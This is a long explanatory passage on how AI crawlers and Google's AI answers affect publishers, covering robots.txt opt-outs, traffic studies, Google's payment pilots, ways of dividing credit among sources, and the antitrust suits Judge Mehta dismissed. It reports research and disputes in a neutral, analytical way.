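In a controlled test, researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on the university's own websites and studied 40 days of server logs, which included 130 bots that identified themselves (Kim and colleagues, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The bots were less likely to obey strict rules than lenient ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), however, found that the large AI companies' crawlers mostly complied, with the clear exception of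 ByteDance's Bytespider.

TollBit, which sells publishers a system for charging bots, reported that 13% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about scraping, and AI companies would argue that users prompted some of these requests. But this count misses any bot that pretends to be a person.

In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, tested whether the AI search service Perplexity obeyed robots.txt. Its staff set up new websites that no search engine had listed, refused all bots in robots.txt, then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers, and Cloudflare accused it of switching to a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's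 traffic for Perplexity's.

A website can refuse named crawlers from big companies more effectively than it can refuse AI search tools and anonymous scrapers. One anonymous scraper is enough to weaken the market for a publisher hoping to sell access, because it can pass the content to a buyer that never visits the site.

### How many publishers refuse

*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, groups sites by how many AI crawlers they blocked, with counts that add up to 509 sites. Of these, 259 (50.9%) blocked none and 123 (24.2%) blocked 21 or more. Among the 250 that blocked any, almost three quarters blocked at least 11, so most publishers that block crawlers seem to apply a blanket policy instead of choosing between companies.

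The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism checked widely used news sites in ten countries at the end of 2023 and found that 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while 24% blocked Google's AI label. Some publishers may have left Google's label unblocked because they wrongly feared that blocking it would harm their place in Search.

Refusals are more common among sites that developers especially want. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training data sets, including C4. Within a year, new robots.txt rules had put about 5% of the text in C4 off limits to AI crawlers. The share was 28% among C4's most important and best-maintained sources.

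### Pages already collected

A refusal today does not change a model that has finished training. If the newspaper blocks Google-Extended in its robots.txt file in December 2026, any Gemini model already trained on its stories will not change. A publisher may have already lost much of its bargaining power over an archive that crawlers have been copying for ten years, but it still has bargaining power over new reporting, which nobody has copied yet.

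Copies on other sites cause more trouble, because the newspaper's robots.txt file covers only the newspaper's own address and has no effect on a news aggregator that reprints the pool story. A workshop report from the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards documents, describes a related "crawl time vs. inference time" problem. A crawler reads the owner's preference when it collects a page, but the company may later use the data for several other purposes, and the people or systems doing so may never receive the preference. For pictures, at least, an owner can write a refusal into the image file, and it stays in copies unless somebody removes it.

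### Permission first or opt-out

Under an opt-out, a company may use a page unless the owner objects, while an opt-in requires the company to ask first. Google favors the opt-out for training, though it believes American law requires neither.

The practical argument for opt-outs is strong. The web has billions of pages, and many of their owners have died, lost interest or left no address. An opt-in rule would exclude all of those pages, including many that their owners would have been glad to share. Search engines could hardly have started if they had needed a signed agreement from every site. A speaker at a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) meeting defended robots.txt on similar grounds, calling it simple, scalable and already familiar to publishers.

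*Somesite I Used To Crawl* includes a survey of 203 professional artists, most of whom had never heard of robots.txt. Many also keep their work on platforms that do not let them edit the file. An opt-out system treats these artists as willing to have their work crawled. It also requires owners to keep up with every new crawler, including those from companies they have never heard of, while the companies know which sites they are crawling.

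The comparison with search also has a weakness, because an owner who forgets to opt out of training gets nothing in return, whereas Google's index did little harm by default since it brought owners free visits. The case for asking first is therefore stronger when the owner is easy to find and the use replaces a visit, as when a chatbot summarizes today's newspaper. An opt-out is probably the only rule under which anybody would use the abandoned blog.

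Defaults can also change without a new law. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, which turned an opt-out into something close to an opt-in for those sites.

### A shared signal

An owner who wants to refuse training everywhere has had to list each company's crawler by name. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed a single instruction instead. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft, in which the name of a use replaces the name of a crawler:

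```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Microsoft will honor the instruction from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. Anthropic has started work on it but hasn't given a date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. At Google, the instruction will also keep a site out of Gemini's grounded answers, so, as with Google-Extended, a site can't use it to refuse training alone.

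The instruction comes from a draft by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. It has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. The instruction could still become the standard in practice with the largest companies behind it.

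The IETF's group on AI preferences has worked on the problem for nearly two years and has adopted two drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) specifies how to attach those choices to a page, for example by writing "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt or sending it with the page.

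The group has nearly agreed on what "AI training" and "search" mean. It is still arguing over grounding and other uses of a finished model, where publishers have the most to lose. Cooper also finds it notable that the October proposal has no equivalent signal for search, even though the two companies that run almost the entire web search market support the proposal. They could have made it simple for a site to allow search while refusing training.

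### Putting a price on the page

None of these signals lets a site set a price. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other web companies backed in September 2025, tries to change that. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable license file. In the license, the site could allow search for free, refuse training, and charge for AI answers, either each time a crawler fetches the page or each time an answer uses it. A collective can negotiate on behalf of many sites, much as songwriters' societies collect royalties from radio stations. At launch, no large AI developer had agreed to pay on these terms, and crawlers can ignore a license just as they can ignore a refusal.

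Charging per request is harder to ignore. Cloudflare began a private test of "pay per crawl" in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server withholds it and replies with a price and the long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler agrees to pay, it gets the page, and Cloudflare bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site.

At one cent a request, the 12 million scrapes that the executive described to Press Gazette would have cost $120,000. The site would have earned much less, because a company that had to pay would fetch fewer pages. A charge per request is also a poor measure of value, because an AI company might fetch the bridge story once, for a cent, and use it in a million answers. RSL's charge per answer reflects value better, but the publisher would have to trust the AI company's count.

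Such a system must also identify the crawler making each request. Some crawlers now sign their requests cryptographically, and Google has been testing this with a few of its own since May 2026. A signature lets a crawler prove its identity, but websites still need other ways to detect crawlers that disguise theirs.

Google is the hardest company to charge, because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. A newspaper that demanded a cent from Googlebot would risk its place in Search. To deal with such crawlers, Cloudflare now sorts AI bots into search, agents and training, and lets a site treat each differently, PPC Land reported. Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes how a site can refuse training in robots.txt while a mixed-purpose crawler still collects its pages for search, if the crawler's operator lets site owners check how it uses their data. If Google agreed to this, the newspaper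 could check how its pages were used instead of taking Google's word.

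## From search visits to payment for AI answers

Few publishers tried to charge Google for crawling their sites, because Google sent them readers who saw advertisements and sometimes subscribed. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, describe this as the basic arrangement for most of the web's history. Nobody had to work out what a single article was worth, because visits compensated the publisher and a useful article brought more of them.

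AI answers can use a publisher's article without earning the publisher any money. Google needs a small-town newspaper's report on the local swimming pool at least as much as it did before, but the newspaper earns nothing from a resident who reads the AI answer and doesn't visit its site.

### How many clicks disappear

The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In January 2026, the researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and Google as their main search engine. The 1,065 who took part installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results, and moved everything else up. Participants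 generally didn't work out what had changed. For the third, the extension sent every query to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search.

About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on unpaid results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38%. PPC Land reported that a June revision put the fall at 39.8% and found that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, and people didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more often.

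The 40% applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Using the first draft's figures, 42 of every hundred searches lost 0.23 clicks each, or about ten clicks. If the other 58 also produced 0.61 clicks each, the total would fall from 61 to about 51, a drop of 16%. A site that answers common questions would lose more, and a site that people look up by name would lose less. The losses were concentrated where the summary appeared at the top of the page. The first three results lost the most clicks, so publishers that had worked hardest to rank well had the most to lose.

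The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, so the experiment didn't measure what happens on phones, where a summary can fill the whole screen. The results from the third group are less informative because many people dropped out or used other extensions to get around AI Mode. The group's remaining members clicked through to publishers much less than the control group did.

An earlier study used a more representative sample but did not randomly assign participants. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google queries. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They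 ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

AI Overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, where people might click less anyway. Chapekis and her co-authors at the Pew Research Center adjusted for the type of query and each person's habits, and the differences remained. They reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so they may have misclassified some. Still, the drop from 15% to 8% is close to what the experiment found a year later. Only 18% of searches in the Pew data produced an AI Overview. The samples differ, but the summaries had probably become much more common by the time of the experiment.

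*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages when AI Overviews arrived in the United States. This method doesn't rely on volunteers, but, as Agarwal and Sen point out, something else could have changed English traffic at the same time.

AI Overviews probably account for some of the readers that news sites have lost, but they cannot explain the whole decline. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separates visits that come from search from direct visits, in which people go straight to a news site. Before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, direct visits were already falling while visits from search were broadly stable. Afterwards both fell. Google also made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, so the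 fall in search visits may have more than one cause.

### Google's account of the same traffic

Google disputes that the web as a whole is losing out. Stein and Zaidi (2025), two Google executives, wrote in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that Google's products send "billions of clicks per day" to websites, and Erickson made the same claim for Search in June 2026. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in an August 2025 blog post that the total number of unpaid clicks was "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning ones where the visitor does not quickly go back to the results. *AI features and your website*, Google's guidance for site owners, similarly describes clicks from pages with AI Overviews as "higher quality".

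"Billions" of clicks is too vague to show whether traffic has fallen, since five billion and three billion would both qualify. Reid's claim about the trend is more useful, and it could be true even if the experiment is right. If clicks per search fell by 16% but people made 20% more searches than the year before, total clicks would hardly change. The experiment found no increase in searching, but it lasted two weeks, and habits may change over years. Traffic could also shift substantially between sites while the total stayed stable. Reid acknowledged in the same post that some sites were losing traffic while others gained, and said that people increasingly wanted forums, videos and podcasts.

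Google's claim about quality is easier to test. Agarwal and Sen measured how often people left a site immediately and how long they stayed, and found no difference between visitors who had seen AI Overviews and those who had not. Even if Google were right about average quality, publishers could be worse off. Suppose a page gets 100 visits from search, and 60 of those people stay to read. An AI Overview removes 40 visits, 30 of them by people who would have left immediately. The share of visitors who stay rises from 60% to 83%, but their number falls from 60 to 50.

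In the experiment, people without AI Overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches, and finding information just as easily, as people who had them. This weakens Google's most obvious defense of the summaries, that people like them. The survey could have missed a saving of a few seconds per search, but it showed no sign of a benefit large enough to justify the lost visits.

Google could argue more convincingly that if it removed its summaries, some people might move to ChatGPT or another chatbot, and publishers could lose those visits anyway. The experiment can't test this, because it changed Google Search for a few hundred people and nothing else in the market.

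Google has the records that could settle most of these disagreements, but the reports for site owners described in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) don't show clicks from AI features separately. If Google published clicks per search by type of site for the past three years, outsiders could check Reid's claim directly.

### What the white paper offers

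The white paper's grounding pilots are for websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers, a much narrower scope than "value exchange" suggests. "Meaningfully" implies a minimum contribution, and someone has to decide which pages reach it. A report on a council's vote about the town pool fits "freshness and factuality" because it is new and checkable. A columnist's essay on why the town should keep the pool fits less well, even though it might supply half the arguments in an AI answer about the controversy.

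The other offer is payment for "specialized, non-public content", including creative and educational material. A recipe site whose pages are all free to read has no such content to sell. Google says such arrangements are the most likely to be "sustainable for developers and meaningful for the ecosystem", but gives no prices or terms. It goes further in the paper's executive summary, claiming that "the industry is progressing mechanisms for value exchange with creators".

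Google was already paying some publishers for content in its AI features before June. According to Erickson, it pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search, including in those features. It also pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries through Google News Showcase. The American newspaper in the swimming pool example would not qualify for the European program.

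### Article overviews in Google News

Google started its News AI pilot in December 2025. The first members included the Guardian, Der Spiegel, El País, the Times of India and the Washington Post, according to a statement quoted by Press Gazette. One experiment puts AI-written overviews of articles on a participating publication's Google News page, to give people "more context before they click through". Search consultant Glenn Gabe spotted the feature on the Washington Post's page the next day, PPC Land reported. By June the pilot had grown to more than 200 publications.

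Unlike an AI Overview in Search, an article overview summarizes a single article, with the publisher's agreement. The publisher receives a fee, and also gains a visit if the reader clicks through to the article. If readers learn enough from the overview that they don't click, the publisher depends on the fee.

On 25 June, the day Google published its white paper, The Information reported that Google wanted much more from the pilot's members than permission to summarize. PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026) summarizes the terms, which came from an unnamed source. Publishers that joined would give Google broad rights to use their content, possibly including the right to train AI models on it. Publishers that declined would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for having their articles featured in Google News, because Google plans to end that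 program. MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* (2026) also reported that the broader permissions would let Google train its models on publishers' work.

Google told The Information that people's news preferences were changing and that it had been expanding its partnerships through the pilot to explore how AI could attract "more engaged audiences". This statement explains why Google would move money from an old program to a new one, but not why it needs training rights to test article overviews.

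The request is also in tension with the white paper, in which Google says that training on public pages is already lawful without permission. Google might still want a license, since it would offer protection if a court disagreed and could cover articles behind a paywall. These are sensible reasons, but they mean that the right to train has some value to Google, and a publisher should expect a higher fee for granting it than for allowing a summary on a news page.

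### The AI contribution pilot

The AI contribution pilot is the program closest to the white paper's wording, and it was already running in some form when Google wrote about it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) reported references to it in Google's help pages in April. Davies and Guaglione reported in September that Google approaches publishers itself and that the pilot includes many sites outside news. It has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. Participants see a monthly earnings figure in a Search Console panel and can leave at any time.

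A site earns money when its content "contributes significantly" to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app, according to the help document quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). Content counts only if Google's system uses it while generating the answer, when it can influence what the model writes. A page earns nothing if the system uses it only afterwards, to confirm a fact or add a link.

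Suppose the model writes that the council voted on Tuesday to close the pool. If it takes this from the newspaper's article, the newspaper qualifies for payment. If it takes this from the council's minutes, and the system then checks it against the newspaper and adds a link, the newspaper gets no money. The resident sees the same answer and link in both cases, so the newspaper cannot tell from the outside whether Google owes it anything.

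The rule is also narrower than the white paper, in which Google praises websites that contribute to "factuality". A page that Google uses only to catch mistakes before a resident reads them earns nothing under the pilot, even though it surely contributes to factuality.

About 100 publishers were receiving money by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The amounts vary enormously. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, lists the reported payments:

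- One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, a meaningful part of its revenue.
- Another that joined a few months before the report had received about $50,000 to $60,000, which it described as a small part of its business.
- Several smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

For several small and medium-sized sites, the money came to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Rijo points out that this figure describes only the bottom of the range, although some coverage presented it as the average for the whole program. Sites on niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. This may be because Google pays for content that it can't easily find elsewhere, though Google has not confirmed this.

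| | News AI pilot | AI contribution pilot | Deals for specialized content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | More than 200 news publications | About 100 websites of many kinds, approached by Google | Owners of material that is not on the open web |
| What Google pays for | "Enhanced content rights", special delivery methods and AI experiments | Pages that significantly influence an AI answer as the model writes it | Access to the material and its delivery |
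| Who measures it | No usage measure reported | Google, which shows the site a monthly total | Depends on the contract |
| Reported payments | None | From under $1,000 over several months to over $1 million a year | None |
| Rights granted | Broad, possibly including training | Grounding is the paid use; no training right reported | Depends on the contract |

### What one answer would have to pay

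An invented example shows how much depends on the way Google counts. A website gets 1,000,000 visits a month from search and earns $20 in advertising for every 1,000 visits, or two cents a visit. AI answers cost it 25% of those visits. The payment it needs per answer is:

p = (V × d × r) / A

V is the site's monthly visits, d the share of them it loses, r its revenue per visit and A the number of AI answers for which it gets credit. The site loses 250,000 visits a month, worth $5,000. If its pages ground 500,000 answers a month and it gets credit for all of them, it needs one cent per answer to break even.

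A 25% loss is plausible for some sites but not all. In the experiment, an AI Overview removed 40% of clicks. At that rate, a site would lose 25% of its search visits if about five-eighths of them had come from searches that now trigger an AI Overview.

The break-even price changes quickly when Google gives credit for fewer answers. The shares in the second and fourth rows, and the five sources in the third, are also invented:

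| How Google assigns credit | Credited answers | Income at one cent each | Price needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer that uses one of the site's pages | 500,000 | $5,000 | 1 cent |
| Only answers that a page significantly influenced (30%) | 150,000 | $1,500 | 3.3 cents |
| Equal shares among five sources in each answer | 100,000 | $1,000 | 5 cents |
| Only answers that would have been worse without the page (10%) | 50,000 | $500 | 10 cents |

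The actual pilot most resembles the second row, but Google hasn't disclosed how many answers qualify for payment or how much it pays for each. If this site received a monthly payment equal to 0.1% of its $20,000 in monthly advertising revenue from search, it would get $20, or 0.4% of what it had lost.

If one lost visitor in 2,000 would have bought a subscription worth $100, the site loses 125 subscriptions, or $12,500, on top of the lost advertising revenue. To recover both losses, it would need 3.5 cents per answer even under the most generous rule. Some of the lost visitors read answers that Google based entirely on other sites' pages. A payment for contributing to answers, however Google calculates it, would not compensate the site for those visitors.

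Google couldn't afford to compensate every source in full at these prices. Its search business took in about $198 billion in 2024, and it said in March 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, which comes to roughly four cents of revenue per search. Paying five sources one cent each would cost more than the average search brings in, and Google shows no ads on many factual questions. So even a generous program would probably leave some publishers worse off than under the old arrangement, and someone would have to decide which ones.

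### Dividing the credit among sources

Google hasn't said how it judges whether a page contributed "significantly". Several methods are possible, and they can give very different results for the same answer.

Counting links is the simplest method, and anyone can check the count. But a model may take most of an answer from one page and link to four others, and Google excludes links that it adds afterwards. Another method compares the answer's wording with that of each source. This rewards a page that the model paraphrases closely, but it can miss a page that supplied the crucial fact, such as the date the pool closes.

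A third method removes one source, generates the answer again and measures how much worse it becomes. This works well for an exclusive story, since there would be no answer about the land sale without the newspaper's investigation. It fails when sources overlap. If ten outlets report that a bridge has collapsed, Google can drop any one of them and write the same answer from the other nine. The method then scores each outlet's contribution as zero, even though Google needed at least one of them to write the answer.

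The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, deals with this problem. It imagines adding the sources one at a time in every possible order, and gives each source the average improvement it makes when it arrives. With ten identical reports, the first to arrive makes the whole answer possible and the rest add nothing. Each report comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a tenth of the credit:

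credit per outlet = (1/10) × 1 + (9/10) × 0 = 1/10

This seems much fairer than paying none of the ten sources. An exact calculation would take a lot of computation, though, because it would need a score for each of the 1,024 combinations that ten sources can form. Google could estimate the result from a small sample of combinations, or calculate it for a few thousand answers a month and pay on that basis.

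But the Shapley value can reward copying. If one of the ten outlets reported the story and the other nine rewrote it, those nine would still collect nine-tenths of the money. A program meant to reward original reporting would need to identify who published first, and perhaps who sent a reporter to the bridge. Google already groups copies of the same article for its search index, but recognizing a rewritten story is harder.

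### Flat fees and payment by use

Other AI companies have mostly avoided the measurement problem by paying large publishers a fixed sum. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. It also reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Google has avoided large lump-sum deals with major news publishers, as Davies and Guaglione note, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a flat fee of about $60 million a year for access to its content.

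A flat fee gives a publisher income it can plan around, and the two sides don't have to agree on what an answer is worth. But the publisher takes the risk that its content will become more valuable. The invented website could sign for $60,000 a year and recover exactly what it loses in advertising. If AI answers then used its pages three times as often and replaced more visits, the fee would stay the same until the contract ended. Flat deals also tend to go to publishers large enough to negotiate them.

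Under payment by use, publishers earn more as their content is used more, and small sites can join because nobody has to negotiate with each of them. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a plan like this in August 2025. It set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from a subscription called Comet Plus, with payments based on visits, citations in answers and tasks performed by its AI agent. Microsoft opened a marketplace in February 2026 in which publishers set terms for the use of their content and receive reports on how AI products use it.

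Google's contribution pilot pays publishers by usage but has no published rate. A publisher's income varies with usage, yet it can't check the usage count or predict the rate. That makes the deal worse for publishers than a flat fee or a known share of revenue. However, a site can join without hiring a lawyer and doesn't appear to give up any other source of income.

### What publishers object to

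The most common complaint is that nobody outside Google can check the payments. Participants told The Information that they had no idea how Google calculated them, and the amounts changed from month to month without explanation. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, adds that publishers say Search Console does little to help them track the changes. In Davies and Guaglione's article, one publisher called the pilot "quite black box". An executive at another publisher told The Information that Google seemed to be testing an arrangement in which it alone sets the price of publishers' work.

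Google replies that this is an early-stage pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishers who knew the exact formula would write pages to exploit it. But Google could publish the number of qualifying answers and the average rate without revealing how its system identifies a significant contribution. It already does something similar on YouTube, where most creators in its partner program know they receive 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos.

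Google also describes the payments as an addition to the traffic and tools it already provides. This would be a good answer to complaints about small sums if traffic were steady. But when a site is losing visits because of AI answers, the payment has to replace part of the value of those visits, and $1,000 over several months will not cover much.

Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione call the payments a "legal fig leaf", small sums that let Google say it compensates publishers while denying that it has to. They may be partly right, but the payments, like Google's deals for non-public content, could also help publishers argue in court that a licensing market exists. Several larger publishers have declined to join, hoping that Google will improve its offer.

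Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, objects that new controls over AI features do not give publishers a way to earn money from them. Stronach, in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*, quotes him as saying that publishers also find it very hard to work out what their content is worth to AI. The contribution pilot partly addresses the first complaint but does little about the second, since a newspaper can't tell from a monthly total which articles earned the money.

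Agarwal and Sen doubt that money alone can replace visits. A visitor may come back, sign up for a newsletter or become a subscriber, and the publisher learns what its readers want. A payment from Google brings none of these benefits and makes the publisher more dependent on Google. They suggest this may be why Reddit and similar sites have hesitated to renew their licensing deals. They also found that links inside AI Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, so paying for each citation would leave most of the loss uncompensated. They would prefer Google to make its source links much more prominent and test designs that lead people to the original pages.

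Google says it is working on more useful links. If they brought publishers more visits, no one would have to put a price on an answer. But better links can bring only a limited number of extra visits to the pool story, because a resident who wanted to know whether the pool was closing already has the answer, and only some residents will want to read how the councillors voted.

Payment by use may also change what publishers write. Some participants told The Information that they see the pilot as a chance to learn what content is valuable to Google's AI and adapt theirs. This could be good for readers if it rewards accurate, up-to-date pages. But a page of pool opening times might be used in thousands of answers a month, while an eight-month investigation of a land sale might be used in a few hundred, all within a week. Search traffic already favored the opening times to some extent, but a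 newspaper could hope that readers of the investigation would subscribe. Google's monthly payment doesn't offer that chance.

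## Bargaining power, competition law and compulsory payment

Google wants publishers and AI companies to agree on payment between themselves. In the white paper, Google writes that balanced copyright rules give both sides the certainty they need to "collaborate on mutually beneficial partnerships and commercial agreements". Google does not ask Congress to require any payment.

There is a reasonable argument that such deals produce a fair price. Each side signs only if it expects to gain, and both know more than an official does about what an archive earns or an AI answer is worth. The price can also vary with the material, so an exclusive investigation earns more than a page of swimming pool opening times. If Google offers too little, the publisher can sell to OpenAI, Amazon or Microsoft instead.

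But a price agreed this way is only fair if the publisher can say no. Within a decade of Google's first indexing news sites, search referrals had become the main driver of publishers' revenue, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*. That makes Google much harder for a newspaper to turn down than OpenAI, which it can refuse with little loss. Digiday has asked whether marketplaces for licensed content can grow if Google doesn't take part. The legal certainty that Google wants would weaken publishers further, because a company that is sure it can train on a page for free has little reason to pay for it.

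### What it costs to refuse

Suppose the small-town newspaper would earn $10,000 a month from search visits without AI answers, and that AI answers reduce that by $2,500. Suppose its reporting is worth $4,000 a month to Google in those answers. If the newspaper could refuse the AI use, keep its place in Search and recover the lost visits, it would turn down any offer below $2,500 a month. Google would pay up to $4,000, so they might settle in the middle, at $3,250.

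Now suppose that refusing the AI use means leaving Search altogether:

lowest acceptable price = loss from AI answers − loss from leaving Search

= $2,500 − $10,000 = −$7,500

The newspaper would let Google use its articles for free, and would even pay up to $7,500 a month to avoid being dropped. A price of zero here reflects the newspaper's need for Google rather than the value of its reporting.

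Google's newer controls, where publishers have them, make the choice less stark, but no control can help the newspaper when ten outlets have the same story, as with the collapsed bridge. Refusing then brings back hardly any visits, and both the lowest price the newspaper would accept and the highest price Google would pay fall to almost nothing. To get a good price, a publisher has to be able to refuse the AI use separately, and its reporting has to be hard to replace. Competition law might secure a separate right to refuse, but only exclusive reporting or an agreement among publishers to bargain together makes the newspaper hard to replace.

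### Three lawsuits before one judge

American publishers have tried to use competition law against Google, mostly with two theories. *Tying* means selling one product only to customers who also take a second one. Google would be tying if it sent a newspaper visitors from search only if the newspaper also took another Google product. *Reciprocal dealing* means buying from someone only if they buy from you. Google would be doing this if it supplied search visitors in return for articles, and used its power over those visits to get the articles for AI as well.

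All three main cases went to Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He dismissed them before the publishers could demand Google's internal documents.

The first case came from newspapers much like the one in the example. The named plaintiffs were the Helena World Chronicle, one of three Arkansas weeklies that Andrew Bagley publishes and co-owns (Dudley, 2026, *Publishers lose Google case, for now*), and Emmerich Newspapers, which runs 22 news sites in Mississippi. They wanted to be able to opt out of AI Overviews without falling in the search results, and wanted Google to ask before training on their work, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google*.

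Mehta ruled against them on 20 March 2026. The opinion, US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, deals with several claims:

- **Monopoly in search.** A private plaintiff has to have suffered its injury in the market where competition is restrained. The newspapers described themselves as suppliers to that market, but Mehta found that they had lost profits and licensing fees as publishers of news, which is a different market. They also described themselves as buyers of search traffic, and Mehta found no facts to show that they had bought anything.
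- **Monopoly in online news.** The newspapers put Google's share at 66%, by counting every visit to Google, YouTube and Gemini as a visit for news. Mehta called this "utterly fanciful", since it included people watching old music videos. The newspapers had also conceded that it was fairly easy to start an online news business.
- **Tying.** The newspapers said Google supplied search traffic only if they supplied news for AI. Mehta answered that, if anything, Google was the one "buying" the news. They then tried to recast AI Overviews as the second product, but Mehta considered it a feature of Search.
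- **Acquisitions.** The newspapers challenged Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind, but they had missed the four-year deadline for damages by many years.

Mehta noted that Gemini, unlike AI Overviews, "may very well be a separate product", but this didn't help the newspapers because they don't buy Gemini either.

Chegg, which sells study help to students, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, made stronger legal arguments for the same grievance. They relied mainly on reciprocal dealing. In its brief, Penske Media (2026) claimed injury from underpayment for its content and from lost search traffic. It also defined separate markets for search referrals, content that Google takes in, AI content and online publishing.

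Google replied that it had no duty to index publishers on their preferred terms and that declining to do so was a lawful "refusal to deal", according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. It added that publishers could block indexing entirely and that it had never guaranteed anyone traffic, PYMNTS reported.

On 30 September Mehta dismissed both cases. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and the companies had shown only that they expected traffic. "But an expectation is not an agreement," Mehta wrote (quoted in TheWrap, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, 2026). Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed Over No Agreement With Publishers* that the complaints contained no negotiated terms and no messages in which Google had agreed to anything.

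The tying claims also failed. Chegg and Penske had cited a California case in which a similar claim by Yelp survived (Wilts, 2026, *Chegg, Penske lean on Yelp case in bid to keep Google antitrust*), but this did not persuade Mehta. According to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, Mehta rejected the attempted monopolization claim because the companies had defined the market too vaguely, and he did not rule on their state-law claims.

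The more power a search engine has over publishers, the harder it is to prove the agreement that Mehta requires. A search engine that publishers can't leave doesn't have to promise them anything to get their content, whereas one with many rivals might. Mehta applied the rule for reciprocal dealing as it stands, but it is badly suited to a company in Google's position.

According to The Media Copilot's *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (2026), Mehta was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but wrote that antitrust law cannot replace lawmakers' power to address the economic harm innovation may cause. All three sets of plaintiffs had already amended their complaints once. Chegg and Penske could appeal, and private parties in federal civil cases normally have 30 days to do so.

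### Treating Google as a buyer

A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer. If a valley has 50 dairy farms and one creamery, the creamery can pay less for milk than it would if it had competitors. Some farmers eventually quit, so the valley produces less milk. Singer (2023) applied this idea to newspapers and the big platforms in *Addressing the Power Imbalance*, before Google introduced AI Overviews.

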